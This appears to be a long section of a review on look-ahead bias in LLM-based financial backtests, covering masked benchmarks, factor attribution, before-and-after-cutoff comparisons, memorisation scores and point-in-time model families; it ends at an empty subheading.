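The main comparison in KTD-FIN covers ten models, all blinded and using tools, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Five of them beat the index, which rose 36.9%. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues split each day's returns with a regression across all the shares:

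r(i,t) = f(t) + Σₖ x(i,k,t−1) λ(k,t) + ε(i,t)

Here r(i,t) is the return of share i on day t, and f(t) is the return common to all shares. The x terms, calculated from earlier data, measure the share's exposure to each of nine style factors, such as momentum (having risen over the past year) or volatility. λ(k,t) is the return that day per unit of exposure to factor k, and ε(i,t) is the part of the share's return that neither the market nor the style factors explain. An agent's stock-selection alpha is the sum of the ε terms, each multiplied by the share's weight in the portfolio.

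Suppose all shares have a common return of 1% on some day, and each unit of momentum adds another 0.5%. Share A has two units of momentum and rises 3%. The regression predicts 2%, so ε is +1%. Share B has one unit and rises 1%. The regression predicts 1.5%, so ε is −0.5%. A portfolio split equally between them earns 2%. Of this, 1% is the common return, 0.75% comes from momentum and only 0.25% comes from choosing these two shares over others with the same momentum.

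The table shows the results in per cent.

| Model | Total return | Common | Style | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
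| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

The three parts don't add up to the total return. The total is the median run's compounded return, while the parts are averages over runs and probably sums of daily returns. For GPT-5.5 the parts add up to only 36.9%, which suggests that its runs differed widely.

Nine of the ten models had negative selection alpha, including four of the five that beat the index. The paper gives no margins of error, but in Wang's runs alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2 points a year, or about 11 points over the length of this test. By that rough guide, the alphas of the first six models in the table are indistinguishable from zero and those of the last four are clearly negative. Those four also traded the most. GLM-5.1 bought and sold about 100 times the value of its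 portfolio each year, which at KTD-FIN's fees would cost about 22% over the whole period. If the attribution uses returns after costs, fees explain part of the worst results.

Beating the index in a masked test therefore doesn't by itself show skill. Even if masking had removed every memory, an agent could have beaten the index by holding volatile shares that had recently risen, and the ten models did lean towards such shares. Zhu and colleagues also trained 18 conventional forecasting models on earlier price data, and 14 of them beat the index with no knowledge of the companies.

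A negative alpha doesn't show that a model failed to reason either. The model may have interpreted the indicators correctly and still earned nothing, because other investors had acted on them first. Wang found similar results for large American companies. In 91 runs of six models, no alpha was statistically significant, and the agents' trades did about as well as random picks from the same sector on the same day.

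### BlindTrade

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, went further by giving their masked agents news. Their system, BlindTrade, covers the companies that were in the S&P 500 on each date from January 2020 to August 2025. It replaces the ticker AAPL with STOCK_0026 and uses Google's Knowledge Graph, a public database, to replace names such as "iPhone" and "Tim Cook" in headlines.

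Four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, then score each share. One looks at momentum, one at news, one at whether the price has moved too far, and one at risk. A neural network combines their scores with an embedding of two agents' written reasons, and another program sets the weights of a 20-share portfolio.

The masking has obvious gaps. The prompts state the real date and tell the model not to use later information, but this instruction works poorly. The risk agent also receives a description of market conditions on that date. Jeon and Lee didn't run a guessing test or a version with real names, and they acknowledge that they didn't directly validate the anonymisation.

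To check whether the scores predict anything, they calculated the rank correlation between each agent's scores and returns 21 days later. It was 0.011 for the risk agent, 0.006 for the news agent and about zero for the other two. On data from 2025, which they call the holdout, the risk agent's correlation rose to 0.05. But they also kept only the features that stayed informative on the holdout. The final trading test covers the same months, so they apparently chose the system's inputs partly using data from the test period.

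In another check, they randomly shuffled the network's scores among the shares. The average rank correlation with returns fell from 0.015 to 0.0004, which they take as a sign that the signal is legitimate. But shuffling breaks any link between a score and its share, so the correlation would also have vanished if the model had recalled every outcome perfectly from memory.

From January to August 2025, BlindTrade returned 32.2%, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.40, compared with 8.5% and 0.64 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Without the language model's scores and reasons, its Sharpe ratio was 1.14. BlindTrade's returns were nearly twice as volatile as the fund's, and Jeon and Lee didn't separate the effect of stock selection from that of market and style exposure.

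Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the model had almost no outcomes from this period to recall, even without masking. The result is some evidence that the system works without memory, but it doesn't show that masking removed any memory. In a version trained on earlier data and tested on 2024 as well, BlindTrade's Sharpe ratio for 2024 was 0.34, far below the fund's 1.70. Memory doesn't seem to have helped much in 2024, even though that year fell before the cutoff, but market conditions in the two years were also very different.

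### Whether the stated reasons drive the trades

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale need not identify what drove a decision. *From Knowing to Doing* relies on rationales for its claim that masking changed how the model traded, and it prints only 14 of them.

Models also describe their knowledge differently depending on the prompt. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) asked GPT-5 about past events, then told it that the current date was earlier. The share of answers claiming prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. BlindTrade's prompts also state a date, so the fact that its agents' reasons show no hindsight is weak evidence that they didn't use any.

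Removing the supposed cause is a better test. The agents in Wang's study gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. When Wang hid the headlines from two of the models, their average return changed by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. With headlines, they sold 31.4% of the shares they held that had just had bad news; without headlines, they sold 31.2%, so falling prices had probably prompted the sales. However, all five models that traded actively were more likely to buy shares with favourable news scores, so news may have influenced their purchases without making them more profitable.

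KTD-FIN's records would allow a similar test. The software can translate the aliases back, so researchers could compare which shares the model bought on the same day with and without names. Buying Moutai only when it was named would show that the name mattered, whatever reason the model gave, while buying it either way would show that the "liquor leader" rationale didn't drive the choice.

In BlindTrade, the written reasons affect the portfolio because the network receives them as input, but this doesn't reveal why Gemini gave a share a high score. The comparison without the language model removed both its scores and its reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons contributed on their own.

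A model may remember a period without using the memory, so *HindsightBench* (2026) tests separately what a model can recover, what it recalls and what affects its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Luna's recollections of how individual shares moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, but Wang found that its forecasts were no better for named shares than for anonymous ones.

### Adding news and filings

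KTD-FIN's low identification rates would probably rise if text were added. Its software only has to translate tickers and dates in known fields, whereas a headline can identify a company by mentioning a product, a rival or a lawsuit. Models can identify companies from masked earnings calls and groups of headlines, and BlindTrade supplies up to five headlines per stock, along with the date.

Leaks also accumulate over a run. Because an alias stays the same, one revealing headline identifies the share for the rest of the run if the agent keeps notes or can look up old news. If the chance of such a headline is 1% a day, the agent has a 63% chance of seeing one within 100 days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

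An agent can undo the mask by combining numbers from different tools. Wang's blind runs set every share's first price to 100 and rescale per-share amounts in headlines to match. If a tester rescaled only the prices, an agent could find earnings of $6.13 a share in a filing and a price of 28 times earnings in a headline, and work out that the real price is about $172. To prevent this, the tester has to apply the same constant to every per-share figure from every tool.

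Wang concedes that blind mode doesn't hide every clue, but doesn't report how often a model could identify the companies from the masked headlines. A guessing test for such an agent should cover a whole run and let the guesser call the same tools as often as the agent can.

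## Comparing results across the training cutoff and scoring exposure

Most of the checks so far change what the model reads. A tester can also leave the inputs alone and compare the model's accuracy on data from before and after its training cutoff. If accuracy is 60% on the older data and 55% on the newer data, memory may explain the difference. This explanation holds only if the cutoff date is right, the two periods are equally hard to predict, and there are enough forecasts on both sides to rule out chance.

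### Two matched half-years

In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) made this comparison with AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading system in which several AI agents analyse shares and another sets the portfolio. Once a month the system divided its money among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. Benhenda ran it from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. Holding the five shares returned almost the same in both periods (25.3% and 24.8%). The table gives each strategy's alpha over holding the shares, in percentage points.

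| Strategy | Alpha, 2021 | Alpha, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Following moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
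| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Benhenda attributes the fall in the first three rows to look-ahead bias, but two periods with the same average return can differ in how easy it is to pick the best shares. The alpha of random weights, which involve no memory, fell by 10.3 points, and the two simple rules below the Pitinf models moved by about 2 and 11 points. The language models' alpha fell by more than any of these, but each model made only six monthly allocations per period, and Benhenda gives no margins of error.

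The largest fall is also the hardest to interpret. Benhenda gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a cutoff of July 2024, the month in which the later period begins. But the comparison with GPT-5.1 described earlier suggests that the model's training data included outcomes from the last quarter of 2024. If so, at least half of the later period came before the actual cutoff, and a lack of memory can't explain why the model did badly in it.

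The Pitinf models offer better support for Benhenda's reading. They are commercial models whose knowledge is meant to end in January 2020, so both periods were new to them, and their alpha barely changed. Pitinf-Small is weak evidence because its return stayed within 0.3 points of the return from holding the shares, so it had almost no alpha to lose. Pitinf-Large, however, beat the shares in both periods.

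Benhenda also argues that larger standard models decline more because they have memorised more, and those memorised patterns become misleading once the market changes. The two Llama models don't fit this, since the larger one lost less alpha and did better in 2024.

### When old knowledge looks like a leak

Accuracy could fall after the cutoff even if the market were perfectly stable and the model had memorised no outcomes. Training gives a model a lot of information about the months just before its cutoff. The model can legitimately use this information to answer questions about the following weeks, but it becomes less useful over time.

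Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured this effect with ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training text. They split each model's questions at the middle date. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasters. Someone who mistook the middle date for the cutoff would have wrongly concluded that all four models had memorised answers.

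They suggest looking for a sudden drop at the cutoff instead, because knowledge should go out of date gradually, while memory of outcomes ends when the training text does. The method worked well on dated programming problems, where other researchers had already documented leaks. Relative to models with later cutoffs, success rates dropped by 9 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at its own cutoff. Neither had a significant drop at any other model's cutoff.

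Results for forecasting questions are less clear. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two related models had made in real time, and found a drop of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. Only 60 questions came before the cutoff. When they compared GPT-5.5 with two models from other companies, the drop was 0.034 and not significant. The method also needs a cutoff date accurate to about a month, and it measures leakage only near the cutoff, which may differ from leakage in a backtest of 2015.

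Another option is to subtract the change in a second model that has seen none of the outcomes. This works only if both models' knowledge goes out of date in the same way. Zhang and Stadie found no significant leak in any of the five models they tested when they used GPT-5 as the second model, but the estimated leak for one of the five rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo instead. A weak model forecasts poorly at any distance from its cutoff, so it has little recent knowledge to lose, and the tested model's normal decline then looks like a leak.

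Undetected leaks can still matter, because a faint memory improves a Brier score a lot. Suppose memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability H to the outcome Y. The squared error becomes

(1 − w)²(H − Y)²

If a model would forecast 40% without remembering the outcome, and the event happens, its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If partial memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. That reduction is three quarters of what the model would gain by remembering the outcome fully and forecasting 100%.

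### How many forecasts the comparison needs

Researchers often add a few months of data from after the training cutoff as a robustness check, and conclude that there was no leak if accuracy looks similar before and after. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reject this inference because real skill and undetected memory give statistically indistinguishable results in a small sample.

A calculation shows how large the sample has to be. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time before the cutoff and 55% after it, with n independent forecasts in each period. The standard error of the difference is

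√(0.60 × 0.40/n + 0.55 × 0.45/n) = √(0.4875/n)

By the usual one-in-twenty standard, an observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of observing one that large, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 × √(0.4875/n) gives

n = 2.80² × 0.4875/0.05² ≈ 1,530

So the tester needs about 1,530 forecasts on each side. With 100 on each side, the chance of detecting the 5-point difference is about 11%.

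Adding older data helps only up to a point. Even if the tester knew the before-cutoff accuracy exactly, detecting the difference would take about 780 forecasts from after the cutoff. With 200 of them, the tester could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 percentage points or more.

Share forecasts also aren't independent, because most shares rise or fall with the market. If a model makes 50 forecasts a day and the correlation between any two being right is 0.1, those 50 provide as much information as about 8.5 independent forecasts (50/(1 + 49 × 0.1)). Collecting the equivalent of 1,530 independent forecasts would then take about 180 trading days, or nearly nine months. The four-cell design described earlier usually needs even more data, because it estimates a difference between two gaps.

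The problem is worse for quarterly economic statistics, which add only four observations a year. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) had language models read statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, then used these readings to estimate current-quarter GDP growth for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024. When the models' training text covered the outcomes, the typical error ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller than with models that had seen only earlier text.

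None of these differences was significant, but the test could reliably detect only improvements of 8.8% to 13.1%. The result also depended heavily on the pandemic years. Without 2021, every model that had seen the outcomes did worse than the models that hadn't, and without 2020 nearly all did better. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from memory.

### Live trials and the shrinking window

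Live trials avoid the problem of an uncertain cutoff. In DeepFund (2025), for example, language models make investment decisions from current market data, so nobody has written about the outcome yet. But researchers have to wait for the market to produce results.

The forecasting company FutureSearch reports a live test in *Backtesting with LLMs*. Its agents forecast the revenue, margins and payouts of every S&P 500 company on 5 August 2025. A paper portfolio that bought the most undervalued shares and shorted the most overvalued ones returned 26.6% by May 2026, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. If this is an annual ratio, its standard error over nine months is about 1.2 (1/√0.75). Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but nine months is too short to estimate the true ratio precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 5.4. A company also has more reason to publish a good record than a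 bad one.

Live records also go out of date when developers release new models. FutureSearch says the models it would use have cutoffs within roughly the past year, so it can test them on only a few months of events. Testing on events from a year ago or more would require an older and much worse model. A model replaced after six months never reaches the 180 trading days in the example above, and its record doesn't show how well its replacement will do.

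The window could disappear if developers start training models continuously on the news. Even small updates meant to fix faults might add later information, although FutureSearch has never seen this in its tests.

A short window also limits which forecasts testers can check. FutureSearch forecasts company finances as far ahead as 2035, but its tests use questions that resolve within months. Success on those questions is only indirect evidence that the long-range forecasts are accurate.

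### Scoring how familiar a text is

An exposure score uses a model's token probabilities to estimate the likelihood that a text was in the training data. Researchers can use it to compare cases within one period, without needing a second. If the model forecasts better when the score is high, memory may be helping.

In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the first version of their paper with the Kodak example, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) used a score called Min-K% Prob. It relies on the observation that a text missing from a model's training data usually contains some words to which the model assigns very low probabilities. The score averages the log probabilities of the least likely 20% of tokens. For example, if a headline has ten tokens and the two least likely have probabilities of 1% and 4%, converting the average back to a probability gives √(0.01 × 0.04) = 2%. Gao and colleagues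 called the result Lookahead Propensity, or LAP.

In that version, a one-standard-deviation rise in LAP increased the predictive effect of Llama-3.3's headline judgements by about 37%. But the increase was concentrated among the smallest fifth of companies. When the analysis treated the two groups separately, a rise in LAP reduced the predictive effect for the other companies. This is odd because GPT-4o, at least, recalls the least about small companies when asked directly about share prices, so the score may have been measuring something other than memory.

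Later studies suggest that it often does. OLMo-2's training text is searchable, so Arunkumar and colleagues could check the score against it. They searched for distinctive 14-word passages from 416 Federal Reserve documents and found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none of those released from 2023 on. The latest document they found was dated 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

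They then used the AUC to measure how well Min-K% Prob could separate two groups of documents. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen document from one group scores higher than one from the other, so 0.5 is chance. Min-K% Prob separated short policy statements from meeting minutes with an AUC of 0.83. But among documents of the same type and year, it separated those found in the training text from the rest with an AUC of only 0.54.

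Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, found a different confound when they compared scores across models. They gave seven open models the same prompts about share prices and tested whether five such scores could be used to identify the models whose training period included the prompt's date. The best scores reached an AUC of 0.99, but some models find nearly any text more predictable than others do. When they rescaled the scores within each model to remove this difference, the AUC of all five fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

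### Scoring recall of the outcome

Gao and colleagues replaced the score in the June 2026 revision of their paper. Instead of scoring the headline, they now use the recall question from the Kodak example, which gives only the company, the ticker and the date. The model answers "up", "down" or, if it doesn't recall, "unknown". The new LAP is the probability that the model commits to a direction:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

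In a separate prompt, the model reads the headline and judges it good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. The researchers then fit the regression

r = a + b × J + c × LAP + d × (J × LAP) + u

where r is the next day's return, J the judgement and u the error. The term a stands for separate adjustments for each company and each date. The effect of the judgement is b + d × LAP, so a positive d means that judgements predict returns better when the model claims to remember the outcome.

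For headlines, b was 0.141 and d was 0.162. A one-step better judgement went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher where LAP was 0, and 0.30 points higher where LAP was 1. The researchers ran the same test on earnings calls, with Llama-3.3-70B predicting how much a company would invest two quarters later. The table shows both sets of results, with effects in percentage points. The t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are significant.

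| | Headlines and returns | Earnings calls and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the judgement, ignoring LAP | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Interaction d | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| t-statistic of d | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| Rise in effect per standard deviation of LAP | 32% | 12% |
| t-statistic of d after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

Gao and colleagues treat the last row as a placebo test. The model can't remember outcomes from after its cutoff, so the interaction should disappear, and it did. But LAP also fell to about one in a million in this period, which left too little variation to detect an interaction of the earlier size, whatever its cause. The fall in LAP is better evidence than the missing interaction, because it shows that the model's output no longer indicated recall once its training text ended.

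The main results also show that a plain comparison across the cutoff can be misleading. In 2024, after the cutoff, the effect of the judgement was 0.44, about twice as large as before. That comparison alone would have suggested that there was no look-ahead bias.

A high LAP doesn't mean that the model's recall is correct. Gao and colleagues also calculated P(up) − P(down), which gives the direction of the model's recall. In the half of cases with the highest LAP, a completely certain "up" was associated with a return only 0.31 percentage points higher than "unknown" was. Daily returns in the sample had a standard deviation of about 4.3%, so accurate recall should have produced a difference several times larger. Many of these answers are probably confident guesses.

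Arunkumar and colleagues found that a model's guesses can look like memory. They asked models whether GDP growth in a given quarter was above 2%, giving them only the quarter. A model trained only on text up to 2011 reached an AUC of 0.60 on later quarters, which it could not have known about. The researchers attribute this to general beliefs about dates and eras. A tester should therefore compare recall scores with those of a model that can't know the answers, rather than with the 0.5 expected from chance. By that standard, six of the seven ordinary models they tested showed memory.

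### The discussant's objections

Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, praised the method but argued that LAP is only a proxy. It therefore has the same two limits as other recall tests. The model may not use a memory when judging the headline, and the headline may trigger a memory that the date alone does not.

Fame is another possible explanation. A model's answers are more likely to indicate memory of large companies and dramatic days, and headlines may predict returns differently for these even without memory. The regression's adjustments for company and date don't solve this, because they let average returns vary across companies and dates but not the effect of a judgement. Jingyu He suggests repeating the test with LAP scores from the wrong date or the wrong company. If the interaction remains, memory of that particular day can't be the cause.

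Jingyu He also found a flaw in the proof that the interaction is positive exactly when there is look-ahead bias. Suppose a model forecasts returns in per cent. For half of the companies it has no memory of the returns, and on average a forecast 1 point higher goes with a return 1 point higher. For the other half it has memorised the returns and gives them as its forecasts, so the same is true. The interaction is therefore zero, although half of the forecasts come from memory. This example matters less when the model only judges good, neutral or bad. If it had memorised the direction of every return, "good" would go with much higher returns than it would without memorisation, so the interaction would be positive.

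The most useful suggestion is to combine LAP with obfuscation. The tester gets forecasts with and without the company's name, then checks whether adding the name moves the forecast towards the model's stated recollection of the outcome. If it does, memory probably affected the forecast. A shift unrelated to that recollection would instead suggest the distraction effect or evidence lost by removing the name.

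### Filtering out suspicious forecasts

If exposure scores worked for single forecasts, a trader could discard the contaminated forecasts and keep the rest. Roy and colleagues built a filter of this kind, which ranked seven models by exposure score for each share and date, then averaged the forecasts of the less exposed models. In March 2026, they reported that the filter raised the Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11.

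They later withdrew that result. They had subtracted trading costs from the other strategies but not from their own, and they had calculated annual figures as if test dates about three weeks apart were consecutive trading days. The second error alone multiplied every Sharpe ratio by about 4.5. The filter also did nothing in 57% of cases, because so many models received the maximum score that it classified all seven as clean.

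In the corrected test on 277 dates, the repaired filter had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37, compared with 0.22 for all seven models together. But dropping the worst model gave 0.38, and holding all the shares in equal weights gave 0.96.

The filter may still have a small benefit that the test couldn't detect with only 277 dates. Roy and colleagues estimate that confirming the observed gain of 2.2 basis points a day would take about 862 trading days. They give the standard deviation of the daily difference as 32.5 basis points, which would require about 1,700 days by the formula above. But their significance test implies a standard deviation of about 23 basis points, which is consistent with 862 days.

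Another flaw in the composite score behind the filter was that one of its inputs was the time between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff. The researchers first judged the score by whether it could tell dates before the cutoff from dates after it, which it did perfectly because that input already contained this information.

### Leaks that neither a mask nor a cutoff stops

Some leaks come from how the tester builds the backtest, so they can affect even a model that remembers nothing and can't identify the company. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025) warn that information from later periods can leak into a test in many ways, which makes claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust.

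Search tools can leak information from after the simulated date. Date filters can let through pages that were updated later, and FutureSearch points out that the choice of results and the text snippets can also leak. Suppose an agent simulates June 2025 and searches for news about the New York mayoral race. If the search engine now ranks pages about Zohran Mamdani higher because he won in November, the order of the results is a clue to the outcome even if every page is old.

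To prevent this, FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question when it asks the question. The agent later searches this archive with no internet access. FutureSearch's second set has 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages. The method is safe because the pages can't change. But they have to be saved before the outcome is known, so nobody can now build an archive this way for a backtest of 2015.

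Revised data can leak future information into a backtest, because governments often correct economic figures months or years after first publishing them. Suppose a first estimate puts GDP growth at 1.8% and a later revision raises it to 2.4%. A backtest that uses the revised figure gives the model information that no investor had at the time. It may also mark a correct forecast as wrong if the question was whether the first estimate would exceed 2%. Arunkumar and colleagues avoid this by giving their system the data as they stood on each date and scoring its forecasts against first estimates. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends the same strict reconstruction of past data.

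Share prices restated after a split have a similar problem, because companies usually split their shares after the price has risen a lot. If a share that traded at $80 appears as $20 in the data, the low price is a sign that the company later did well. Using the prices that traders saw at the time removes this clue.

The choice of companies can also leak information about the future. Suppose nine of ten companies return 10% and the other goes bankrupt. An investor who held all ten equally would lose 1%, but a tester who picks from companies that still exist will see only the nine survivors and a return of 10%. Roy and colleagues acknowledge choosing their 50 shares from the current members of the S&P 100. They argue that this doesn't favour any filter because it affects every strategy equally. But it gives more help to strategies that mostly buy than to those that often sell, and their results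 were best when they left out the model with the most negative forecasts. Benhenda's five technology companies were also famous successes by the time of the test.

Finally, the tester's own knowledge can enter through the prompt. Someone who writes a prompt in 2026 for a backtest of 2007 may tell the model to look closely at mortgage losses, though few investors did so at the time. This hint would remain even if the tester hid the date and used a model with no knowledge of 2008.

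Trying many prompts and reporting the best one has a similar effect. If a tester tries 20 independent prompts with no real predictive power, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one looks significant at the 5% level. The tester should therefore choose the prompt on one set of data, test it on another, and report how many prompts they tried.

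## Comparing a model with a twin that never saw the future

All the checks so far use a model that may already know the outcomes. A point-in-time model is trained only on text written before a stated date, so it can't recall what happened after that date. A tester can therefore give it the original text, with names, dates and figures intact, without the risk that a disguise fails or removes useful evidence.

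This test comes closest to Lopez-Lira and colleagues' definition of look-ahead bias, which compares the actual model θ with the counterfactual θ(t). Two models from one family, with the same design but different training cutoffs, approximate that pair. If the model with a 2024 cutoff forecasts 2016 better than the one with a 2015 cutoff, knowledge of later events is a likely reason. But the test measures the bias only in that family, because a small model with a 2015 cutoff is not equivalent to GPT-4o trained with the same cutoff.

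### Twelve yearly models

*DatedGPT* presents twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The developers selected the text by the date a crawler had collected each page. A page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s, so the 2015 model may contain less information about 2015 than its label suggests. This is harmless for a backtest, because a page collected in 2015 can't describe what happened in 2016.

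Teaching the models to follow instructions was harder, because people or recent models wrote the usual training examples and may have included later knowledge. The developers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro turn each year's web pages into questions and answers, using only words from the page and a fixed list of connecting words. A script rejected pairs that broke this rule, which kept out later names and terms, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, still chose what to ask about.

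To check the cutoffs, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. On company headlines from each quarter of 2013 to 2024, the 2020 model's perplexity began rising around its cutoff and continued to rise, and the other models showed the same pattern at theirs. This makes a large leak of later text unlikely, but a few stray pages would hardly change the average for a quarter.

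### What later knowledge added

The developers then had models rate 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for the share price. The clean setup used the previous year's model for each year's headlines, and the biased setup used the 2024 model for all of them. They also tested PIT-4B, a larger model family from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026). The effects below are in basis points of next-day return per standard deviation of the model's rating.

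| Family | Effect, clean | Effect, 2024 model | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, 2024 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

The 2024 model did better in every row. In the two rows with strong forecasts, the gains were 4.7 and 3.1 basis points, or about a seventh and a tenth of the 2024 model's effect. Each effect has a standard error of about 2.3 basis points, so neither gain alone is clearly distinguishable from chance, although using the same headlines in both setups makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

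The 2024 models may also simply be better at understanding text. PIT-4B's yearly versions are snapshots of a single training run, so the last one was trained on the most text. DatedGPT's versions were all trained on the same amount, but the 2024 one still scored 53.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, compared with 47.4% for the 2013 one. *DatedGPT* argues in response that if more training had made much difference, PIT-4B's clean forecasts should have improved over time, but they were about equally good in every year after 2014.

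### Splitting the biased signal

Let s_f be the clean model's judgement of a headline and s_b the 2024 model's. The developers split the biased judgement into the clean one and a remainder:

s_b = s_f + (s_b − s_f)

They then fitted

r = a + β₁ s_f + β₂ (s_b − s_f) + u

where r is the next day's return, a stands for adjustments for company and date, and u is the error. A positive β₂ means that when the two models disagree, returns tend to side with the 2024 model. The remainder was worth 26.4 basis points per standard deviation for the instruction-tuned DatedGPT (t = 10.65) and 40.1 for the base PIT-4B (t = 10.98). The 26.4 is the premium cited in the first section.

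It greatly overstates how much later knowledge inflated the backtest, which was 4.7 basis points in the direct comparison. β₂ can also be positive when neither model remembers anything. Suppose two equally good analysts read the same headlines and make independent mistakes. When the second is more optimistic than the first, the first has often been too gloomy, so returns tend to be higher than the first analyst's view implied. The same is true if the analysts are swapped. Algebraically, β₂ is the coefficient on the later model's judgement when the regression includes both judgements.

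The yearly models allow a placebo test for this. The 2013 and 2014 versions could both judge headlines from 2015, which are in neither model's training data. If β₂ were about as large in that test, most of the premium would come from ordinary disagreement between two models.

### Why another family showed only a modest gap

He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained two model families, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They used the models to turn each company's daily headlines into embeddings, rather than asking them for judgements. They then fitted a regression on past months only to predict next-day returns from the embeddings, and traded on the predictions. Both families achieved Sharpe ratios comparable to that of Meta's much larger Llama 3.1, so He and colleagues conclude that look-ahead bias in this task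 is modest.

The reasoning is mostly sound. Llama was larger and also had later knowledge, so if neither one hurt it, later knowledge can't have added much. But even over fifteen years, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.25, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

When the same researchers asked models for judgements directly, the gap was much wider. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, report a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 for an instruction-tuned ChronoGPT, 1.53 for Qwen-1.5-1.8B and 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B. Dividing ChronoGPT's ratio by each of the other two, they infer that at least 54% to 62% of the larger models' predictive success would remain without leakage. But Llama-3.2-1B, whose training data also covered the later years, had a ratio of only 0.38. The same division would imply that 250% of its success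 would remain, so these percentages evidently reflect the models' ability at least as much as their memory.

Comparing ChronoGPT's own versions avoids this problem. The 2024 version didn't trade best in every period, as it would have if memory of outcomes had helped much. However, ChronoGPT's judgements barely predicted returns in *DatedGPT*'s test, and a model this weak may remember too few outcomes for the comparison to show an effect.

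The two sets of findings are closer than they look. A gain of a tenth to a seventh is also modest, and the conflict comes largely from the 26.4 figure. The remaining difference may depend on how researchers use the model. A model that answers a question can use a remembered price move directly. A regression on embeddings would first have to find a pattern that means "this share rose the next day" across many companies and dates.

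Tests of PIT-4B with both prompts and embeddings support this explanation. With prompts, the 2024 version did better. With embeddings of news from 2014 to May 2020, Kelly and colleagues found that the clean versions did about as well as the final one. After instruction tuning, the clean versions had an alpha of 11.3% a year against the final version, while the final version had an alpha of 4.5% against the clean ones. The researchers suggest that later text changes a model's embeddings without making them more useful for forecasting returns, because models are trained to predict words, not prices.

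### Small twins and wrong dates

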